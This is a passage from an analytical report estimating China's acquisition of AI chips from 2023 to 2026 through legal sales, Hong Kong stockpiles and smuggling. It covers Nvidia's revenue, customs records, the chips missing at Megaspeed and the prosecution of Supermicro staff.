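ChinaTalk's figure for the MI308X looks too high, though it is a small part of the total. It counts the chip as 0.66 of an H100, which implies about 1,310 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of about 10,500. From October 2023 US rules required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and AMD designed the MI308X to stay within the limits. If its rating is similar to the H20's, the 32,500 chips equal about 5,000 H100e instead of 21,523, and the total falls to about 446,000.

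### Orders that never became chips

Nvidia's filings are also useful because they record completed sales. In the spring of 2025 the press reported that Chinese companies had ordered over $16 billion of H20s since January. At $11,400 each, that would be 1.4 million chips. Washington then imposed its licence requirement, and Nvidia sold only about 400,000 in the quarter to April. An estimator who counted the reported orders as deliveries would have overstated China's H20 holdings by about a million chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer had buyers for.

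American licences did not bring the trade back. The US government began granting them in the summer of 2025, but Nvidia reported no H20 revenue from China for the quarter to July, according to Fortune (2025). It sold some H20s outside China, so even a model made for one country can be sold elsewhere. Nvidia later reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the licences, or roughly 5,000 chips. For practical purposes, H20 sales to China ended in April 2025.

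### A forecast built on the H200

The H200 was supposed to restart legal sales. In early 2026, after Washington had agreed to license it, Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling and export controls, forecast how much computing capacity China would acquire that year. He measured it in another unit, the B300-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia B300, the Blackwell chip that made up most of Nvidia's sales by late 2025. His central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. For scale, he noted that a single campus that Oracle was building for OpenAI in Texas would hold over 300,000.

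Converting this to H100e takes an assumption about the B300's rating. ChinaTalk puts the B200, its predecessor, at about 2.5 H100s, and the two Blackwell chips are nearly equal at 8 bits. On that basis:

| Part of the forecast | Share | B300-equivalents | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | about 60% | 192,000 | 480,000 |
| Huawei Ascends made in China | about 25% | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad | the rest | 48,000 | 120,000 |
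| Total | | 320,000 | 800,000 |

The interval becomes 375,000 to 1.5 million H100e. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the first row is also equivalent to 480,000 H200s.

That number depends on the format used for the rating. The B300 is much faster on 4-bit numbers than on 8-bit ones, while the H200 is no faster on them. By TPP, which counts the B300's 4-bit speed, a B300 equals about 3.8 H100s, and the same 192,000 B300-equivalents would be about 730,000 H200s. The format also affects comparisons between countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much computing capacity from chips made in 2026 as China if Blackwell chips were rated at 8 bits, and 49 times as much if they were rated at 4 bits.

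### The chips in Hong Kong

In December 2025, before any Chinese approval, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February and would take orders for new production in the second quarter, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). One of the article's sources said that nothing was certain until Beijing agreed.

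Washington approved sales on a large scale. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had permission for more than 400,000 chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains that the main American limit on volume capped shipments to China at half of what Nvidia shipped to US customers for domestic use. Under that cap, Nvidia could ship 600,000 H200s to China only if it shipped at least 1.2 million to American customers.

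China then restricted the imports itself. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. The first reported deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by then each company had a US license for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. They were to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

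In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, in a story CNA ran as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months. If "several" means three to six, about 30,000 to 60,000 had reached the mainland this way. High prices on the mainland suggest that few H200s had arrived. A server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) there at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the server, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia charged $22,000 to $30,000 for a Hopper chip in 2025.

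Nvidia's accounts for the same months are hard to square with the stockpile. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported as data-centre revenue. At Epoch AI's prices:

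$2,400,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 H200s

$2,400,000,000 ÷ $22,000 ≈ 109,000 H200s

Even this count of H200s may be too high because, according to Financial Express, Nvidia did not say how much of the revenue came from that model. At the same prices, 600,000 H200s would have brought in $13 billion to $18 billion.

| Stage | H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by Washington for three companies | over 400,000 | unnamed sources, in Cybernews |
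| Expected approvals by Beijing | possibly under 200,000 | The Information, in CNA |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | two unnamed people, in CNA |
| Sold in the quarter to October 2026 | at most about 80,000–110,000 | Nvidia's revenue ÷ Epoch AI's prices |
| Received by large internet companies | about 10,000 each | one unnamed person, in CNA |

Nvidia is unlikely to have booked the missing sales before February, because it said in its annual report of early 2026 that it had earned nothing yet from licensed H200s. That leaves only the two quarters from February to July. More likely, many of the chips still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, or server makers in other countries had bought them and Nvidia recorded the revenue there. The figure of 600,000 may also be too high. Revenue does not show where a chip is, but it is the firmer number, because Nvidia has to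 answer for it to its investors, while the stockpile figure comes from two people whom Reuters does not name.

The Hong Kong chips are also hard to place in a total for China. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and Nvidia combines the two in its filings, so a count based on sales would include these chips as soon as Nvidia booked them. That count suits an official asking which chips have left American control, but chips in a warehouse without power don't yet add to what Chinese developers can use. Legal purchases by November 2026 come to about 500,000 H100e without the Hong Kong H200s and about 1.1 million with them. ChinaTalk's figure of 460,000 excludes the H200s in both places because it leaves out orders that were still unconfirmed.

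Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes. If any of these came from the Hong Kong stock, Nvidia's licensed sales already include them, and an estimator who also adds them to smuggling would count them twice.

Grunewald's forecast implies that China would acquire 480,000 to 730,000 H200s. The reported stockpile of 600,000 falls within that range, so he judged the scale of American supply about right. But only 30,000 to 60,000 H200s are known to have reached large companies on the mainland, at most an eighth of his lower figure. If China gets only those H200s and the rest of his forecast holds, its total for 2026 would be 140,000 to 152,000 B300-equivalents, at the bottom of his interval. The total may still turn out higher, since Epoch AI forecasts 880,000 H100e from Ascends alone, more than his whole total. In that case,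 his total would look more accurate than his breakdown of where the chips would come from.

### Workstation cards

With H200s stuck at the border, Chinese companies turned to a product that needed no licence. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, for a total of over $35 billion. The report, carried in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, puts orders from all Chinese customers at more than 6 million cards. Nvidia designed the card for professional workstations, but the buyers want it mainly for inference. It has as many processing cores as Nvidia's best gaming card and 84 GB of ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*.

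None of these cards belongs in a count of what China holds in 2026. dpa-AFX's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Most of the orders will probably go unfilled. One source told Reuters that partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, and another said that Nvidia could make no more than 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027.

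It is less clear whether to count the workstation cards after delivery. Epoch AI tracks only flagship AI chips, leaves out gaming cards, and rounds sales of the L40, a weaker data-centre card, down to zero. This simplification made sense while Chinese companies could buy H20s by the million, but hundreds of thousands of workstation cards running chatbots in data centres would do the same work as the H20s did.

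The export rules put an upper bound on the omission. A workstation card that needs no licence must have a TPP below 4,800, which means less than 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 0.30 of an H100. If Nvidia delivers 5% to 10% of the 3 million cards the three companies ordered, that adds 150,000 to 300,000 cards, or at most 45,000 to 91,000 H100e. Counting all the orders as filled would add up to 910,000 H100e, about twice the legal total since 2020.

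## Customs records and the chips missing at Megaspeed

Nvidia's revenue does not show where its chips are, but customs offices record goods entering and leaving a country. In December 2025 Bloomberg used such records to show that Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia had found at Megaspeed's sites.

### Product codes and trading partners

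Customs offices in nearly every country classify goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit codes that has no code for AI chips. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers of every kind, including AI chips, phone processors and washing machine controllers. Complete servers come under 8471, the heading for computers, and many circuit boards for servers come under 8473.30, for computer parts. The same chip can therefore leave one country as a processor, leave the next as part of a board, and enter a third inside a server. Some countries add digits to make finer distinctions, but these digits differ between countries.

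Published customs totals mainly give the value of trade. When they include a quantity, it may be in kilograms, or it may count a server with eight AI chips as one item, the same as a server with none. A billion dollars of trade under the computer heading could be 3,300 AI servers at $300,000 each, containing about 27,000 chips, or 100,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each.

Analysts can also compare one country's exports with its partner's imports. Suppose Taiwan reported $10 billion of server exports to Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $8 billion of server imports from Taiwan. The other $2 billion might have gone to China, but the two figures can differ for other reasons. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and the two customs offices may put the same server under different codes. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values do not. Goods also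 pass through third countries. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that companies under investigation there had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia without the servers entering the Singapore market, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Taiwan might record Singapore as the destination of such a shipment, while Malaysia records Taiwan as the origin.

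The comparison is also badly suited to finding diversion, the point where a controlled chip leaves its lawful supply chain for a forbidden destination. In the schemes prosecutors describe, the servers reach Southeast Asia openly, and both trading partners record them. They disappear on the next leg, where a smuggler can give customs at both ends a false description.

### Invoices sent to Singapore

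Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year to January 2025 attributes $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore, 18% of the company's total and more than it reported for mainland China and Hong Kong together. But Nvidia sorted this revenue by the customer's billing address. It said that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there. Pravda.Ru's *Singapore court charges five individuals and four firms* reports that Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

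An analyst who treated the difference as missing chips would get an enormous number:

$23.7 billion − 2% × $130.5 billion ≈ $21 billion

At Epoch AI's estimate of $22,000 to $30,000 per Hopper chip, the Singapore line amounts to 700,000 to 950,000 chips. Most of them presumably went to ordinary data centres in other countries, so the size of the line is not evidence of smuggling.

Nvidia's revenue line for Singapore can also miss chips that do pass through the country. Singapore prosecutors have charged five people and four companies over servers that contained, or may have contained, Nvidia chips. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the servers came from the American makers Dell and Supermicro and went to Singapore companies before they were exported to Malaysia. The latest defendant faces 41 charges over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026), or about 7,300 chips if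 each server held eight. Nvidia sells to the server makers, so it probably recorded its revenue from those chips under the makers' billing addresses rather than under Singapore.

### Records of single shipments

Data companies also sell records of individual shipments, which can name the importer, the product, the date and the value. These records avoid the problem with codes when the description names the product. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, for example, cites a record from the data platform Sayari of an Nvidia GPU baseboard that arrived for Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, on 18 November 2025.

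C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched customs records for restricted Nvidia chips on their way to China. It identified 50 export shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments averaged $268,000, close to the price of one server with eight Hopper chips, so all 50 may have held only about 400 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because they cover a six-month window of government records and count only chips that the documents explicitly mention. The findings are good evidence that these routes exist, but they provide almost no evidence of how many chips move along them, because smugglers have good reason to leave the product's name off the form.

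### How Bloomberg found the gap

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It buys Nvidia servers, places them in rented data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power, with Alibaba as a leading customer. This was generally legal before the remote-access rule of November 2026. Because Megaspeed imports hardware openly, under its own name or its affiliates' names, its purchases are much easier to trace than a smuggler's.

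Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the company Big Trade Data. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the investigation, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding and November 2025. The shipments contained at least 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites at the US government's request and catalogued servers and racks that Bloomberg described as "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs".

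136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs not found

$4,600,000,000 ÷ 136,000 ≈ $33,800 per GPU, including its share of the server

50,000 × $33,800 ≈ $1.7 billion

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that 80% of the missing chips were B200s, which makes the whole missing stock equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. The figure would be about 50,000 if none were Blackwells and about 125,000 if all were. Epoch AI includes the missing chips in its estimate of chips smuggled to China but allows for the possibility that none of them were smuggled there.

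The import total depends on the database used and the affiliates included. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published two months before Bloomberg's report, found nearly $2 billion of purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary in records from another trade-data company, ImportGenius. Much of the difference from Bloomberg's total probably comes from the narrower scope and earlier date. The Times also found that most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions, so Nvidia's own list of sales to Megaspeed might be much shorter than the customs list.

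### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the 50,000 may come from double counting. A server that Megaspeed brought into Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records, and a faulty server sent abroad for repair and returned could appear twice in one country's records. Bloomberg may have corrected for this. The records could also undercount Megaspeed's chips, because they cover only Malaysia and Indonesia and the company has a Thai subsidiary.

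Bloomberg and Nvidia may also have counted different things. Huang's late-2025 slide counted Blackwell dies, and each chip has two. If Bloomberg's 136,000 also counted dies and Nvidia's inspectors counted whole chips, Megaspeed imported at most 102,000 chips and the gap is at most 16,000. The average price would then rise to about $45,000 per chip, including its share of the server, which is also believable. But if the gap were only a difference in units, Nvidia could easily have said so in answer to Bloomberg, and it pointed to warehouses instead.

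#### Chips in transit

Customs officers record a server when it enters the country, which may be months before anyone installs it. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, yet Bloomberg found $787 million of imports after that, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Server makers may have delivered these from stock they already had. At the average value above:

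$787,000,000 ÷ $33,800 ≈ 23,000 GPUs

If all of these had arrived before Nvidia's count and none had yet reached a data centre, they would explain a little under half of the gap. The other 27,000 would have to have been waiting since the first half of 2025 or earlier, long enough to count as being in storage.

#### Chips in storage

Nvidia's explanation is that the missing chips were in storage. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Nvidia later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found there. Huang has since said that Nvidia "counted every one".

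Leaving more than a third of its chips in boxes would be expensive for a company that rents them out, but it is possible because data-centre space and electricity are scarce in much of the region. Outsiders can't check Nvidia's statement without knowing how many chips are in the warehouses. It is also unclear whether "all" refers to the 136,000 chips in the customs records or only to those in Nvidia's own sales records. A count in 2026 can't show that the same chips were there in 2025 unless Nvidia matched their serial numbers to the original shipments.

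#### Sites that Nvidia did not visit

Installed chips need a lot of power. Grunewald estimates that $2.5 billion worth of servers in another smuggling case would have required over 100 megawatts. At the same ratio, the missing $1.7 billion worth of chips would need about 70 megawatts, and a site that large has a lease and electricity bills that Megaspeed could have shown to inspectors. Chips spread over several smaller sites would be easier to overlook.

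Nvidia gave US officials a list of eight operators whose data centres it had visited, but two of them said that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Either some of the 86,000 chips were not where Nvidia thought, in which case the gap is larger than 50,000, or the operators knew the tenant by another name. The second explanation is quite possible, because the tenant in Malaysia is Speedmatrix.

#### Lawful resale

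Megaspeed could have sold servers to another company in Southeast Asia. A sale within Malaysia would leave no customs record. Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export advanced American chips in July 2025, so servers that left the country earlier needed no permit from its trade ministry, whatever their destination. This explanation is the hardest for outsiders to test, but Megaspeed could prove it more easily than any other because it would have contracts and payment records. In its reported statements, Megaspeed has denied any illegal transfer but has not named a buyer.

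### Evidence that some of the chips reached China

ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that some of Megaspeed's servers went from Malaysia to Century Litong, a technology company in Shanghai, in violation of US export controls. The report does not give the number of servers. If it is right, lawful explanations cannot explain the whole gap, though they could still explain most of it.

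Two people who know Alice Huang, a former managing director of Megaspeed, told The Information that she had helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That is 104,000 more chips than Megaspeed is known to have imported, so at least that many would have had to come from elsewhere or from purchases missing from the records. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how many of the 240,000 were Megaspeed's chips.

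Chinese financing documents have also led Bloomberg to restricted Nvidia hardware inside the country. One Shanghai company had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a $14 million loan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). Bloomberg used the rack's serial number and a public warranty database to trace it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte found in its records that it had shipped the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, but the company could not say how the equipment got to China (Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*). Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted hardware to the site.

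A single rack holds about 0.14% of the missing chips, but its serial number connects one machine in Shanghai to one sale in Malaysia, which customs totals cannot do. This link doesn't depend on prices, codes or assumptions. An inspector who had the serial numbers of everything Megaspeed imported could check them one by one against the machines in its data centres and warehouses.

The public evidence therefore fits anything from a few hundred to 50,000 diverted chips, or more if the customs records are incomplete. The Journal's report makes it unlikely that no chips were diverted, and Nvidia's unpublished warehouse count makes it unsafe to assume that all the missing chips were smuggled.

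### Who has counted the chips

| Date | Who checked | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | Nvidia | Megaspeed blocked the inspection of some boxes |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore officials | on-site check, no count announced |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia, at the US government's request | about 86,000 GPUs |
| By October 2026 | Nvidia, at more warehouses | "substantially" all, no number |
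| From November 2026 | law firm hired by Megaspeed | census announced |

The blocked inspection became public only at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. Huang testified that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list after inspectors were denied access to some boxes, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Huang riferisce lo stop a Megaspeed*. US officials date the listing to June 2025, so Nvidia had reason for doubt months before it counted the 86,000.

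Nvidia also has a commercial interest in finding that no chips are missing, and members of Congress have questioned how carefully it checks its customers. After hearing testimony from the company's general counsel, Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia had "controls like a video game chip making company" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Megaspeed's census has the same conflict of interest, because Megaspeed is paying for it.

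Nvidia wants to use software for some of the inspectors' work. Its Fleet Intelligence program lets customers verify which chips they have and where, for checks by BIS. Nvidia said on 30 November that the program covered over 100,000 GPUs and would become mandatory for smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States. That is less than 2% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by late 2025, according to Huang's slide. The program could send an alert when a registered chip moves or stops reporting, but it can't locate chips that Megaspeed's network bought earlier and never registered.

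### The inquiries in December 2026

American investigators began looking at Megaspeed well before journalists did. In a joint statement summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce and Justice departments say Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The statement, dated 17 November 2026, announced no charges against Megaspeed.

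Six days later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). They now need a licence for any item covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse it by default. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not say a diversion took place, so the listing adds nothing to the evidence about the 50,000.

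Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections and reviews by Nvidia and by the US and Malaysian authorities had found no evidence of illicit transfers, and it reposted the statement in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Malaysia's trade ministry rejected part of this, saying it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits to their data centres were routine monitoring.

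Nvidia says it never knowingly sold chips for diversion. At the December hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible and was still investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). The continuing investigation is hard to reconcile with having counted every chip, unless Huang now suspects affiliates whose purchases the count never included.

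Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed and six individuals was still open in mid-November. The prosecution over the 917 servers is a separate case, and the charges do not name Megaspeed, but the Journal reports that one defendant, Li Ming, took part in Megaspeed's major business decisions. Police want to know whether servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia then went to another country, contrary to what the companies had declared.

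Malaysian police have been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, but the home minister would not say whether they had found evidence (Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026)). The trade ministry and Malaysian customs are also checking whether chips that Speedmatrix imported later left the country. They can look for the required permits for shipments since July 2025, but for earlier ones they have only export declarations, which are of little use if a smuggler declared the servers as something else.

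## Estimates of chips smuggled into China, 2023 to 2026

The gap at Megaspeed was discovered because the company imported its servers openly and inspectors later looked for them. Most smugglers leave less evidence, so an estimate of the national total has to include chips that nobody has noticed. Researchers have been estimating that total since 2023, and their central figures have risen from about 12,500 chips a year to several hundred thousand.

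### From 12,500 chips to 140,000

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* in October 2023, a week after BIS released the rules that restricted the A800 and H800. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the paper, guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China that year. They thought that smugglers who tried to operate on a large scale could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. Their simulations ranged from hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands, with an even chance that the total for 2024 would exceed 12,500.

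Less than two years later, Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. The new median is eleven times the median from the 2023 simulations. It still falls inside their range, but that range is so wide that this does little to confirm them.

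During 2024, reporters at several newspapers found Chinese dealers who sold hundreds or thousands of H100s at a time. Grunewald and Fist cite a report in The Information about a company in eastern China that ordered servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped the company set up a shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that the servers would be there if Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later, the servers left for China.

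Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. On the dealer route, small shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers abroad, and dealers sell them in China:

chips smuggled in a year = number of dealers × chips sold per dealer

For the number of dealers they started from the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 sellers who advertised banned Nvidia chips online, and allowed for 38 to 150. For sales they allowed 17 to 1,000 chips a month per dealer, or 204 to 12,000 a year. If the values in each range follow the usual lopsided curve for quantities like these, the lognormal distribution, the middle value is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. That gives about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips:

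75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips

In Grunewald and Fist's cloud route, one to ten real cloud companies in Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the dealer route, a 20% chance that they used both, and a 5% chance that the framework was wrong. Most of the volume in later allegations came from schemes that resembled the cloud route much more than the dealer route, although those schemes did most of their business in 2025.

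The sales per dealer are the weakest input. According to the paper, news reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the range it used. Seventy dealers at that rate would have sold only 14,000 chips. The other 100,000 or so chips in the estimate depend on the argument that reporters rarely meet the largest dealers, and the evidence for it is a few single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Those orders show that large dealers existed, but not how many.

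Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites for H100s and H200s in December 2024 and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers said how many they had, the average was about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

They called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings were likely fake and only some sellers on one of the sites gave a quantity. Two sellers may also have advertised the same stock. The result is similar to the main estimate, but it counts the stock sellers claimed to hold at one time, while the main estimate covers a year's sales.

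Even 140,000 smuggled chips were a small part of the computing capacity China acquired in 2024. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that they made up 6% of new capacity for inference and 10% for training. The shares differ because Grunewald and Fist assumed that the H20 reaches far more of its rated speed in inference than the H100 does.

### Counting dealers again

In April 2026, Epoch AI used the same method as one half of a larger model, but accounted better for differences between dealers. In each run, Grunewald and Fist drew one sales figure and applied it to all 75 dealers, so in some runs every dealer sold 204 chips and in others every dealer sold 12,000. This makes the range very wide. Drawing an independent figure for each dealer would make it too narrow, because high and low draws cancel out. Epoch AI combined a figure for the whole market, which raises or lowers all the dealers'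 sales together, with a separate figure for each dealer.

The change also raises the median, even with the same inputs. The median dealer sells about 1,565 chips a year, but the average is about 2,700 because a few dealers sell far more than the rest. With 75 dealers who differ from one another, the total moves towards 75 × 2,700, or about 200,000 chips.

For 2025 Epoch AI had fewer press reports to go on, so it widened the number of dealers to between 20 and 200. It also raised the ceiling on sales for the months from April to July 2025, when Washington had blocked the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China in those months. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, on the assumption that 55% were B200s. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million:

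$1,000,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ $41,700 per chip

$400,000,000 ÷ $41,700 ≈ 9,600 chips in about three months

At that pace the firm would have sold about 38,000 chips in a year, so Epoch AI set an upper limit of 40,000 a year in its estimate of the largest dealers' sales during the ban.

The Financial Times finding is the best single check on the resale estimate because it covers the whole market for a known period. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, or 70,000 a quarter on average. The newspaper found about a third of that quarterly average, and Epoch AI expected more smuggling than average during the ban. The two are compatible because "over $1 billion" is a minimum, but Epoch AI's median can be right only if the reporters missed most of the trade.

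Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips (90% interval 57% to 96%) pass through dealers a journalist could find, and it divides its estimate by that share to account for the rest. This gives 700,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The 82% may be too high. Epoch AI points out that brokers handled every known case of diversion, but a broker who delivers hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers to one internet company has no need to advertise on a website where reporters count sellers. There could also be an error in the other direction, because Chinese sellers often buy from one another. If an importer sells 500 chips to a wholesaler who sells them to a shop, a count of sales by dealers includes those chips three times.

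### The Supermicro case

The other half of the model starts outside China, with chips that someone has publicly accused a smuggler of diverting. Epoch AI collected these allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
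| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Three small cases | about 470 | about 150 |
| Total, as published | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the total in H100e. The Supermicro figure comes from a criminal case. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others. They allege that the men caused Supermicro to sell $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian business, called "Company-1" in the indictment, intending the servers to go on to China. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, about a fifth of the shipments by value went out within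 a few weeks in spring 2025, just before a planned licence rule for Southeast Asia that the Trump administration later dropped.

The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 bought, and the indictment is less definite about how many reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, $510 million, and elsewhere says that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI therefore estimates that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers arrived there.

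Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 2 November. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed but doesn't establish how many chips it moved.

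The case also shows how easily an inspection can fail. According to the indictment, Sun helped set out dummy servers for a US Commerce Department officer to inspect in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Workers had used hair dryers to loosen the real servers' serial-number labels so they could stick them on the dummies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

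In other cases, the value prosecutors announce is far higher than the value of the chips that arrived. A Texas man, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a $160 million scheme to send H100s and H200s to China and Hong Kong. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors said they had stopped about $100 million of the chips from leaving. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea agreement indicates reached China. Dividing the remaining $60 million by that count gives about $34,000 per chip, a normal price, so the two accounts are consistent.

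### Dividing by the share that comes to light

Some of the alleged chips never reached China, and some smuggling never leads to an allegation. Epoch AI corrects for both:

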